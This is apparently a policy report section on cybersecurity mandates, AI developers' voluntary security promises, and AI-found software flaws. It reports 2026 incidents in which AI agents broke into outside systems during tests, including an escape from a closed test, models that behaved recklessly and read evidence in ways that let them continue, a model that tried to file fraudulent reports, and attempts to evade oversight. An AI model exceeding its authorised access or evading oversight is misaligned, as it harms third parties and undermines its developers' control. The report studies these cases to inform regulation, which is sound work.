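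The British government has reported that organisations with the certificate make 92% fewer claims on the cyber insurance that comes with it. That figure surely overstates the effect, since organisations that seek a certificate probably take more care to begin with. St. James's Place, a wealth management company, offers somewhat better evidence. It required more than 2,000 partner firms to get the stricter version of the certificate, which includes a technical test by an outsider, and reported 80% fewer security incidents. Because every firm had to take part, the result does not depend on which of them volunteered, but the figure is the company's own and has no comparison group.

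Where buyers do not insist, few organisations bother. In recent government surveys only about 3% of British businesses said they held the certificate.

The US Secure by Design pledge had no means of enforcement. CISA launched it in May 2024 with 68 software makers, and more than 300 eventually signed. They promised to work towards seven goals within a year, such as wider use of multi-factor authentication and fewer default passwords. Several companies reported real progress, but each signatory chose how to measure its progress, nobody audited the results, and a company that did nothing lost only some goodwill. It is impossible to tell how much of the work the companies would have done anyway.

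American cloud providers face an arrangement closer to the British one. The FedRAMP approval programme will require them to adopt patching rules in line with CISA's new directive by 7 December 2026 (FedRAMP (2026)). CISA cannot give these companies orders, but it can influence the terms on which the government buys from them.

### Compliance without security

Card companies impose the payment card industry's security standard by contract, and it requires much the same controls as a law might. The retailer Target passed an audit against the standard in September 2013. Within about two months, criminals had entered its network with a contractor's password, and they then stole 40 million card numbers. Target's detection software raised alarms, but its staff did not act on them in time. An auditor could confirm that Target had the software, but not that staff would respond to its alarms later.

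One breach does not show that a standard is useless, because the standard may have prevented others. A study of American healthcare organisations gives more reason to doubt mandates. *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector* (Kwon and Johnson, 2014) found that organisations which invested in security before a breach had fewer failures afterwards, but the benefit was smaller when an outside requirement had prompted the investment. Perhaps managers who must meet a requirement buy what the auditor will look for rather than what their own systems need. The organisations that invested voluntarily may also have been better run.

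Agencies don't always comply with a mandate, even when it only calls for paperwork. White House rules required agencies to list every networked device they own, from building controls to laboratory equipment, by September 2024. Two years later, only 7 of 22 agencies had fully met the requirements, according to GAO's *Internet of Things* (2026). The agencies cited technical limits, too few resources and competing priorities. Agencies will struggle to patch devices they don't know they own, though a list alone does not stop an attack.

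### What carries over to AI developers

The clearest measured gain was in federal patching, and it came from requiring agencies to do one specific thing by a set date, with an outside body able to see the result. The size of the penalty explains less than one might expect, since CISA had no penalty for either patching or cloud settings, yet the outcomes were very different. Penalties mattered less partly because the orders applied to civil servants. A company that would lose sales by complying has a stronger reason to refuse, so a rule for AI developers would probably also need a penalty.

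The table shows where each useful feature could apply to frontier AI, and where it runs into trouble.

| Feature | Where it helped, or its absence hurt | A matching duty for AI developers | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific task with a date | Federal patching | Report an escape from a test within 72 hours | Nobody has a comparable list of tasks that make a model safe |
| An outside view of the result | Federal patching | Let inspectors see records of who has accessed model weights | The developer holds nearly all the records |
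| Coverage that companies do not decide | The grid, after NERC set fixed criteria | A threshold based on computing power or test results | Computing power is a rough guide to danger |
| Details that officials can update quickly | CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws | A list of known ways around safeguards that developers must block | Some have no complete fix |

Of the existing cybersecurity rules, those for protecting data carry over best to frontier AI, because securing model weights involves many of the same measures as securing other valuable data, such as multi-factor authentication and limits on who can copy files. Inspectors already know how to check these measures, and a developer could not reasonably argue that they will be obsolete in two days. Incident reporting also carries over fairly well, if the law defines an incident by what the model did as well as by the damage to its developer.

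The evidence is much less useful for judging rules on testing whether a model is too dangerous to release. CISA puts a flaw in its catalogue only when a remedy exists, so an agency that misses the deadline cannot blame the lack of one. Testers who find that a model is very good at hacking may have no remedy to offer except delay, restricted access or more training, and experts may disagree about which is enough. An order to "fix" the model would be more like the cloud directive, requiring many judgements and producing no single visible result.

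Coverage is a more immediate problem for the federal system. Under Executive Order 14409, a company starts the review by asking whether its model qualifies. The early grid standards also let companies decide which of their assets were covered, and most power plant owners decided that none were. Frontier developers have more reason to cooperate than those owners did, because officials have shown that they can take a model offline, but officials can use that power only on models they know about.

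Even a well-designed AI mandate would be hard to evaluate. Romanosky and colleagues had fifty states to compare, and Edwards had scans of a million organisations. With only about five frontier laboratories in the country, researchers could not detect a 6% improvement in security and would struggle to detect one of 15 points. They would have to study individual incidents, as they do with pipelines, and a law that required full incident reports would at least give them the data to do so.

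## Whether AI companies keep voluntary security promises

AI developers have been making security promises to governments since July 2023, so their conduct can now be compared with what they promised. The record is clearest where a company promised to publish something and least clear on the protection of model weights, because a company that fully described its defences would help thieves.

### The 2023 White House commitments

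Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta, made eight commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Four of the commitments concern security. In these, the companies promised to test their models for dangers such as hacking and biological weapons, to share information about risks with governments and each other, to protect unreleased model weights, and to reward outsiders who reported flaws. The other four include labelling AI-generated content and using AI to address problems such as climate change. All eight remained in place after President Trump repealed President Biden's executive order on AI.

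In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the 16 signatories on 30 yes-or-no questions based on the commitments, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. A company earned a point only if its own public documents at the end of 2024 contained enough evidence for a yes. Two researchers separately answered all 480 questions across the 16 companies and agreed on 363, about 76%. The whole team then discussed the rest. Many disagreements arose because the promises were vague. For example, it is hard to say what a company must do to have "protected children".

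Scores averaged 53% and ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. The leading developers did better than average, with the six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaging 74% and the other ten companies 41%. Some promises hardly applied to those ten, which included business software firms such as Adobe and Salesforce.

Other marks overstate how well the companies did. The companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated content, partly because those that made no images or audio got full marks by default. All 16 companies had joined a forum for exchanging information, but only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing non-public information with the government, which they earned by signing agreements with the federal testing centre.

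Companies scored worst on protecting model weights. The three questions were whether the company had described its cybersecurity for weights, whether it had an insider threat programme, and whether it limited access to the staff who needed it. Eleven companies scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two of the three points, and no company earned all three. The paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only 17% fits the other results. With at most two points for each of the other five companies, the average could not exceed 20.8%.

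### What public documents reveal about secret defences

The scores measure openness much better than security, because a zero means that the researchers found no public evidence. The companies had promised to protect their weights, but not to explain how. A company with excellent defences would score zero if it kept them secret, while one with poor defences could earn a point by publishing a paragraph about access controls.

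They also don't show whether the promises changed what companies did. Any company that sells access to a valuable model has a commercial reason to guard it, and some signatories would have done much of the promised work anyway. To estimate the effect of the promises, researchers would need to know what each company did before it signed.

Still, the need for secrecy does not justify every score of zero. For each of the three questions about model weights, at least one company gave a satisfactory public answer, and a thief learns little from knowing that a developer has an insider threat programme. Wang and colleagues suggest that, six months after making a promise, companies report what they have done to keep it. An outside auditor could also examine the defences in private and publish only whether they met a standard. The White House accord of September 2026 calls for outside auditors, but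 its signatories have not yet agreed on the standard.

### RAND's security levels

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* proposed five security levels that could serve as a standard. Each level is defined by the attackers that a developer's defences could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers | Resources behind one attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
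| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hacking agencies, in routine operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The same agencies, in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

An attacker at the fifth level can spend a hundred times as much as one at the fourth, and RAND thought developers would need help from national security agencies to withstand it. Its first recommendations were much more ordinary: keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access to them, and hiring skilled attackers to test the defences.

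The scale makes promises easier to compare, because a company that says only "we protect our weights" could be at any of the five levels. Google DeepMind's February 2025 safety framework recommended the second level for models that could give serious help with hacking or biological weapons, and the fourth for a model that could fully automate AI research. These were recommendations for future models, and Google did not say which level it had reached.

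Anthropic, which uses its own scale of security levels, announced in May 2025 that it was applying its "ASL-3" protections, including more than 100 security controls, to a new model. The protections were meant to stop criminal groups and most other attackers, but not the most sophisticated states, which is roughly the aim of RAND's third level. About a week earlier, Anthropic had amended the standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, a group that RAND's third level includes. Anthropic published the amendment, so it did not deceive anyone, but a company can keep a voluntary promise more easily if it can narrow the promise shortly before having to meet it.

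More recent evidence is mostly indirect. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, includes weight security among the safeguards against its own models, since a model would have to copy itself out to escape. The outsiders' access to Mythos and the alleged recording device at OpenAI pointed to peripheral security weaknesses. Neither is known to have led to the theft of weights, and neither is enough to place a company on RAND's scale. The public knows much more about the security levels developers are aiming for than about the ones they have reached.

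### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from several countries signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each company promised to guard unreleased model weights and to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to explain what level of risk the company would consider intolerable. The company also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below that level.

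By late 2025, twelve of the 20 companies had published frameworks, including all the leading American developers, although xAI had only a draft ready at the time of the Paris summit. That is a fair record for a promise with no penalty, but the frameworks themselves were weaker. In 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues assessed the twelve against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries and scored them between 8% and 35%. A company that combined the best practices from every framework would have scored only 52%. Most companies had not quantified the risk they would accept or said which AI capabilities would make them pause development. The criteria were stricter than the Seoul text, so a low score does not prove that a company broke its promise. Without clear limits, however, it is hard to see how anyone could tell if a company had.

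The signatories had also promised to be open about their safety work. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its first safety document for the model about three weeks later. Sixty British lawmakers accused Google of breaking the Seoul promise. Google replied that it was honouring its commitments. The dispute is hard to settle because the Seoul text sets no deadline for publishing safety information.

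The hardest promise for AI companies to keep is to stop developing more capable models. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped an earlier pledge not to train such models unless it could show in advance that its safeguards were adequate. The company argued that pausing alone would help nobody if less careful competitors carried on. Supporters of binding rules predict that this kind of competitive pressure will lead companies to abandon voluntary promises.

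### Break-ins by AI agents

The 2026 incidents also tested companies because a developer whose model breaks into someone else's computers has to decide whom to tell. The table covers the best-documented cases involving OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in August and The Indian Express in September.

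| Incident (2026) | When it happened | When the public learned | Who heard first | Did a law require the developer to disclose it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 entered outside systems | January | 9 September, from Anthropic | Anthropic has notified the affected parties but has not given a date | Probably not |
| Three Anthropic models entered three organisations' systems | From April | 30 July, from Anthropic | Anthropic's testing partner and the victims, on 27 July, except one it had not yet reached | Probably not |
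| OpenAI agents took over a German wiki | May | September, from Reuters | Reuters reported it before OpenAI confirmed it | Probably not |
| An OpenAI agent entered an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June, US time | 23 September, from the prime minister | The agency running the portal, on 10 September | Probably not in California; unclear in Australia |
| OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face | July | OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July | Hugging Face and the FBI, reportedly before OpenAI noticed | Unclear |

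The last column is a judgement, based mainly on SB 53's test of actual harm or deception. SB 53 was the only American law on frontier AI incidents then in force. The Hugging Face case is the hardest to classify because the models escaped from a closed test. Ordinary data breach laws don't help much, because they require the organisation that holds the data to give notice, and that organisation can't report a break-in it hasn't noticed.

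Anthropic's July disclosure is the best evidence for the voluntary approach. The company began searching its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It checked 141,006 test runs, found all three incidents by the next day and published them within a week. A misconfiguration had left the tests connected to the internet, although the models had been told otherwise. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed anything, so the company could probably have kept quiet.

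But Anthropic's search missed some relevant records, and the company found the January incident only in August, while gathering material for an outside investigation. It then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious. Infosecurity Magazine dates the fourth disclosure to 9 September.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which had apparently believed they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue. It admitted relying too heavily on the models' own account of what they believed. The first explanation blamed the models less, and the correction came six weeks later, though no outsider had forced Anthropic to make it.

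OpenAI's record is more mixed. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites unnamed people familiar with the investigation as saying that OpenAI noticed the Hugging Face break-in well after others had contained it and alerted the FBI. OpenAI did not disclose the German incident until Reuters had reported it, although Nolan (2026) found that the events closely resembled the later attack on Hugging Face. Such secrecy also hurts other developers, because a disclosure can prompt them to look for incidents of their own, as Anthropic did after OpenAI announced one.

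On 16 September OpenAI adopted a framework for disclosing such behaviour more systematically. It covers unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight, and AI systems that coordinate without approval, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. By mid-October the company had described 19 incidents. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported that most dated from May or June, but that OpenAI had found or disclosed them months later. In one, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that OpenAI did not name. OpenAI disclosed the newest incident, from 6 October, within ten days, which suggests that the company had become faster at noticing and reporting.

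Governments can also test models themselves and disclose what they find without waiting for companies to come forward. Cai's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new breaches* reported that in August Britain's AI Security Institute revealed that agents running on OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unauthorised actions during its tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the institute had deliberately given Anthropic's model internet access.

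### The Medicare breach

The Australian case has the fullest public timeline because the government released nearly 100 pages of messages in November. OpenAI had asked an internal model to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, the model broke into a statistics portal run by another, Services Australia, and took both public and non-public data. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model accessed patients' records or personal information.

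According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, nearly eight weeks after it happened, during a review of past training and test runs. The company took another four weeks to tell Services Australia, emailing an inbox the agency kept for tips from the public on 10 September.

OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating first and give the agencies a detailed account. It accepted that it should have shared its early findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and conceded that it should have handled its response better.

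A reporting deadline would have shortened the second delay. If OpenAI had been required to report the breach within 72 hours of discovering it, the report would have been due by 15 August. California's usual 15-day deadline would have fallen on 27 August, still two weeks before the email. Neither deadline would have shortened the first delay, because OpenAI had not yet discovered the breach. To shorten that delay, a law would have to make developers monitor their models during training and testing, which would cost them more than filing a report.

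The government was slow as well. Services Australia checked the inbox once a day and opened the message almost 36 hours after it arrived. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials. Staff worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before ministers were ready to. A mandatory report sent to the same inbox would have gone unread for just as long, so a reporting law also needs an office that reads reports promptly.

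Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach on 23 September at the United Nations in New York. He complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal it (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). After OpenAI apologized, he said the company had since been constructive and open with the government (Xinhua, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system*).

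### What outside reviewers could see

Outside evaluators can check what a company says about itself if the company gives them access. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the danger that AI agents inside these companies might act against their developers. METR stated that, apart from exceptions it identified, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

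In October, METR examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was little risk of its models causing a catastrophe by acting against human wishes (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). METR had only the company's internal risk report to work from. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or cut any part of it, but it cut nothing, and its comments led only to minor changes that didn't affect the conclusions.

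The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to do such damage. They gave less credit to its safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

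Anthropic then expanded METR's access. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that from 15 October six METR staff had nearly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk team, and that the company could not veto their analysis. On 5 November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold Anthropic had set for itself. The finding about the threshold is more useful than a general assurance because it concerns a specific promise.

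Anthropic could no longer block a review, but could still remove confidential information from one. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to keep out details that could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and tell readers that important evidence was missing, but readers could not check the reasoning.

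The access depends on Anthropic's continuing consent. Its agreement with METR to investigate the four break-ins, for example, initially ran for eight weeks, and both sides have to agree to any extension. The agreement allows Anthropic's employees to share confidential information with the investigators. At OpenAI, a public dispute arose over what employees could tell METR.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

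OpenAI had also brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and METR published a detailed report in late August. By 1 October, OpenAI had confirmed that it was parting ways with three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026).

The company said on 9 October that it had fired them for a "breach of trust", after an investigation found they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and gave few further details.

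The researchers give a different account. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports Korbak as saying that the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping advanced models open to monitoring, and the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. The letter also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company.

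Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can talk to an invited evaluator in good faith and still break company policy by sharing something. A developer also has a legitimate interest in controlling its secrets. Outsiders cannot judge the case without knowing what the researchers shared and what the policies allowed.

The effect on their former colleagues depends less on who is right than on whether employees can tell which conversations with an evaluator are safe. Those who can't will probably say less, and the evaluator will learn less from the same formal access. Written permission, such as Anthropic has given its staff, would help. SB 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic dangers to government officials or to responsible people inside the company, but it does not give the same protection to those who talk to a private evaluator.

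### Choosing when and what to disclose

AI companies have kept their voluntary security promises better than a sceptic might have expected in 2023. Anthropic reported break-ins that the victims had missed, and later withdrew an explanation that had made its models look better. OpenAI has described incidents that no outsider seems to have known about, including one in which a model spent someone else's cryptocurrency without permission. Probably no existing American law would have brought most of this to light.

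The companies still decided when to disclose incidents, and often did so only under pressure from others. OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face attack after the victim and the FBI knew of the break-in, and confirmed the German incident after it was in the news. Anthropic acted faster, but its first incident had been in its own records since January, and it started looking only after a competitor's embarrassment.

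The companies also decided what to count as an incident, so their totals cannot be used to compare how dangerous their models are. OpenAI has listed 19 incidents, including misbehaviour that never reached an outside system, such as a model that tried to file fraudulent reports on a test. Anthropic has listed four, all of them break-ins.

A law could make such lists comparable by giving every developer the same definition of an incident and the same deadline. But if Congress copied California's narrow definition, the government might receive fewer reports than OpenAI already publishes by choice.

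## Whether speed protects the United States, and what rules would cost

Binding rules might expose incidents that companies now keep to themselves, but they could still leave the country less safe if they slowed American developers enough. Supporters of speed claim that fast access to strong models helps defenders more than attackers, that binding rules would hold developers back, and that China would then overtake the United States. The first claim is the easiest to test because AI found software flaws on an unprecedented scale in 2026.

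### How many flaws AI has found

A newly published software flaw usually gets a number in an international catalogue called CVE. The total for 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) cites counts of 100,222 from the security company VulnCheck and 97,664 from the tracking site CVE.ICU, which had recorded 48,150 in all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributed most of the increase to people searching code with AI. Some of the growth is clerical, because more organisations can now issue the numbers, according to the public scoreboard Zero Day Clock.

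Microsoft's count of fixes rose even faster. Dontje's *There's only so much code* (2026) reports that the company averaged about 100 fixes a month before June, then published 975 in September and 1,415 in October. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) puts its total for the year above 4,000 by mid-October, compared with 1,261 in its previous record year. Microsoft credits language models for the volume.

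Attackers use only a small share of these flaws. VulnCheck puts the share at about 1.4% and says it has held steady, but a steady share of a doubled total means twice as many flaws under attack. Other counts show a smaller rise. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reported figures from Talos, the threat research unit of the network company Cisco. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reported a count by Google's threat researchers.

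| Who counted | Flaws that attackers used | Change from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck | About 1.4% of the total, or roughly 1,400 by mid-November | About double, if the share was the same in 2025 |
| Talos | Additions to CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws | Up 37% |
| Google | 141 in the first eight months of 2026, and 127 in all of 2025 | Up about two-thirds at a yearly rate |

The counts differ because each organisation has its own test for what attackers have used. None of them measures damage, and one flaw in a popular product can do more harm than a hundred flaws in obscure ones. But all three counts rose, so AI has so far helped attackers as well as defenders. The numbers suggest that it has helped defenders more. Attackers had used only one of October's 1,415 Microsoft flaws when the patches came out, and once Microsoft fixes a flaw, attackers cannot use it against an updated machine.

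Talos expects the surge to level off once AI has worked through the old code. If it does, the expensive clean-up in 2026 may leave software safer. That depends on whether new code has fewer flaws than the code it replaces, and on how much of the clean-up gets finished.

### The gap between finding and fixing

A ProPublica investigation, republished under Techdirt's *bug hunting*, describes a May meeting at Microsoft about Mythos, the Anthropic model behind Project Glasswing. Mythos was finding flaws faster than even Microsoft could patch them. In April alone it had found 90 critical flaws in SharePoint, a program for sharing documents at work.

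Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard of the flaws its models find in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, and of what happens to those flaws. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the first figures in May.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
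| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of flaws with a patch doubled, but the backlog tripled. A growing backlog would count against the argument for early access, so these figures need careful interpretation.

In some ways these figures make the backlog look worse than it is. Many of the reports were recent, so maintainers had had little time to act on them. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 to maintainers without an outside check, and warns that some may be false alarms. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports and confirmed only six, all of low severity. The dashboard also leaves out flaws that Microsoft and other Glasswing partners fix in their own products.

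VulnCheck's figure for fixes is much lower, at 217, with only 15 added since early September. According to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), the figures differ because Anthropic's ledger marks 217 flaws as "fixed", while the dashboard's 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they answered the report. The higher number is the better measure of repairs. Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) found 421 on the dashboard in September, so maintainers patched about 200 flaws in the same two months. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, is still right about the trend, because Anthropic's models produced nearly 12,000 more candidate flaws over that period.

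Human capacity limits how quickly flaws can be reviewed and reported, so a faster model would lengthen both backlogs. By November the models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them. About 94% of those reviewed were real, but the firms could not keep pace, and Anthropic says it has confirmed flaws that it has not yet had the capacity to report.

### Who a patch protects

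A patch protects only the machines that have installed it. It also helps attackers find the flaw, because they can compare the old version of the program with the new one. Google's researchers think it may now be easier for attackers to have AI do this than to search for unknown flaws.

Suppose attackers need 30 days to turn a patch into a working attack. An organisation that installs the patch in three days is never exposed to that attack, while one that takes 43 days, the median in Verizon's study, is exposed for 13. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the first organisation is exposed for two days and the second for 42. Finding the flaw still makes the faster organisation safer, because the patch removes the flaw for good, but it leaves the slower one worse off than if nobody had found the flaw for another year.

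Attacks can begin within a day of a flaw's publication, as they did with OpenEMR, a free medical records program that an estimated 100,000 providers use. VulnCheck published a batch of OpenEMR flaws on 8 November and set up deliberately vulnerable copies to watch for attacks. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that the first attack came the next day and more than 1,000 followed in about three weeks. None of the flaws appeared in CISA's catalogue, so a clinic that relied on that list would not have known to act quickly.

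Waiting to publish a flaw is not much safer, because someone else may find it. Anthropic reports that others are increasingly rediscovering flaws it has found. VulnCheck mistakenly reads the rise in duplicates in Anthropic's ledger, from two to 1,670, as a sign of this, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate there as a repeat of another of Anthropic's own findings. Because of these rediscoveries, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts the time that maintainers get from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, starting in January 2027. Anthropic also admitted that some serious flaws had passed the old deadline without being published. Google's Project Zero got much better results with a deadline that it enforced.

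How quickly an organization can patch safely depends a good deal on money. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reported that Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to patch the flaws that Mythos found. It also listed outages in one week of November at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and two federal agencies, which suggested that hurried patches were breaking systems. A rural hospital has no contractors, and may be right to fear that an untested patch will stop its machines.

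The 2026 figures support giving defenders a head start over the public, but 30 days is shorter than the median time to install a patch. On these numbers, defenders need more time, and those who can't install patches themselves need help.

### Three different costs

People who say that rules would slow developers often fail to distinguish between waiting for a review, filling in reports, and needing permission to release. Some of these burdens are far larger than others.

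| Cost | Available estimate | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| A 30-day review | Between zero and 30 days for each model | The limit in the June order |
| Regular reports on models and security | About 330 hours a year for each company | The Commerce Department's estimate for President Biden's reporting duty |
| Incident reports | About $4,400 for each organisation over eleven years | CISA's estimate of $1.4 billion for industry under its proposed CIRCIA rule, spread over 316,000 organisations |
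| Approval before release | None for frontier AI | Medical devices give the nearest comparison |

A 30-day review delays a release by the full 30 days if the model is ready to go, but not at all if the company would have spent that time on its own tests and on preparing the launch. Johnson reports that the industry's supporters got the June order delayed and changed so that the government's review would not make companies postpone releases.

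Paperwork is cheap for a frontier developer. At $200 an hour, 330 hours of it would cost $66,000 a year. If a new model would bring in an extra $1 billion a year, each day of delay would cost about $2.7 million in sales, roughly forty times as much. A law that required heavy reporting but no waiting would therefore cost a large company far less than a short law that made it wait to release a model. For a start-up, paperwork may cost more than delay. A 2021 study for the European Commission estimated that a company with no quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up for a high-risk AI product, such as software for screening job applicants, and about €71,000 a year to run it.

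Former President Barack Obama objected in September to leaving AI safety to lawsuits, saying "That's not how we treat airlines or drug companies or food companies." Those industries need approval before they sell, and that can be expensive. Ariel Stern's *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty* (2017) found that the first high-risk medical device of a new kind took 34% longer, or 7.2 months more, to get through the American regulator than the devices that followed it. She estimated that this delay accounted for at least 7% of the total cost of bringing such a device to market.

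The novelty of the technology explained little of the difference in approval times. Approval became much faster once the regulator had published objective guidelines for that kind of device. Every frontier AI model is in the position of the first device, because there is no settled test for whether a model is safe enough to release. A licensing law passed now would probably produce long waits at first, and shorter ones only if officials managed to write clear criteria. A statutory deadline would limit the wait, but it might push officials to approve models they had not finished testing.

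The voluntary system also causes delays, as Anthropic and OpenAI found in June. A fair assessment of a binding rule would therefore compare it with a system that already stops releases when officials are worried enough.

### What happened in Europe and California

Several American products reached Europe late or not at all before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. In July 2024, Meta withheld an image-capable model from the European Union, mainly citing data protection. Apple delayed its AI features there and blamed a competition law for large platforms. These cases show that European regulation as a whole can delay a product, but not what effect the AI Act has had.

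OpenAI released GPT-5 in Europe at the same time as elsewhere, five days after the new duties began. This was an easy test of whether the duties delay releases, because the Commission could not enforce them for another year. A company that expects trouble with regulators may also hold back a model without announcing it.

The Act's effect on investment is even harder to judge. According to Stanford University's AI Index, private investment in AI fell by 14% in the European Union and Britain in 2023 and rose by 22% in the United States. The Act was not yet law, but investors already knew it was coming. A month after the duties began, the French developer Mistral raised €1.7 billion. Europe also lagged for other reasons, including less venture capital and fewer large data centres, and nobody can yet tell how much the Act has contributed.

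California's law has been in force since January 2026, and it has not visibly slowed anyone. Anthropic raised $30 billion in February. Both Anthropic and OpenAI, which are based in the state, kept releasing models through the year, and the best-known interruptions came from the federal government. This is decent evidence that a duty to publish and follow a safety framework doesn't hold back a frontier developer. California does not require developers to wait for approval, so its experience is almost no evidence about the effects of such a requirement.

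### Start-ups and apps under European data protection

The best studies of how regulation affects innovation in technology concern the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has governed how companies handle Europeans' personal data since May 2018. Their results suggest that regulation can hold back innovation.

*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compared young technology companies in the European Union with American ones before and after GDPR took effect. The number of European deals fell by 17.6% relative to American deals, and the average deal shrank by 39.6%. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store. About a third of them disappeared when GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps fell by half. The paper estimated that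 consumers would eventually lose about a third of the benefit they got from apps. Much of that loss comes from apps that nobody built, because it is hard to know in advance which apps will turn out to be good.

The law also helped the biggest company in at least one market. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, found that websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15% just after the law took effect. Websites were more likely to drop smaller suppliers, and Google's share grew.

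None of these percentages transfers directly to frontier AI. The GDPR applied to almost every business with European customers, including individual app developers, while the frontier laws apply to a handful of companies and mostly exempt small ones. Some of the venture money that left Europe may have gone to the United States, in which case the gap in investment between the two would overstate Europe's loss. The app study measured costs but not the value of privacy, and some of the lost apps may have made their money from data that users would rather have kept private.

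The pattern that fixed costs hurt small companies most does transfer, and it supports exempting those companies from paperwork. But a start-up that builds products on another company's frontier model would still suffer if a licensing queue delayed that model.

### The distillation accusations

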